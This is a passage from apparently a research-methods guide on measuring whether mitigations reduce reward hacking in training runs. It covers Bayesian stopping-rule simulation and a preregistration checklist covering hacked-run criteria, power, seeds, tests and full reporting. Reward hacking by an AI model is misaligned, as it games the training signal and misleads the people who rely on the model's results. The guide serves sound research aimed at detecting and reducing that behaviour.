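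A team using Bayesian analysis can write down its stopping rule and simulate it with the same reward hacking rate in both conditions, trying 20%, 50% and 80%. If too many simulations end in a false positive, the team can require stronger evidence before stopping.

### Before the first run starts

The team should put the following in a dated document:

- the criterion for a hacked run, the length of every run, and how to count collapsed runs;
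- the smallest reduction worth detecting, and the power to detect it at several plausible baseline rates;
- the number of runs in each arm and the GPU-hours they need, with some to spare for machine failures;
- the list of seeds and their random assignment to arms, with different seeds in each arm unless the analysis is paired;
- the main test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, its threshold, and any correction for testing several mitigations;
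- when the team will look at the results, and what would make it stop or add runs;
- the largest acceptable loss of performance, and the test for it;
- a commitment to report the outcome and onset step of every run, including those that crashed.
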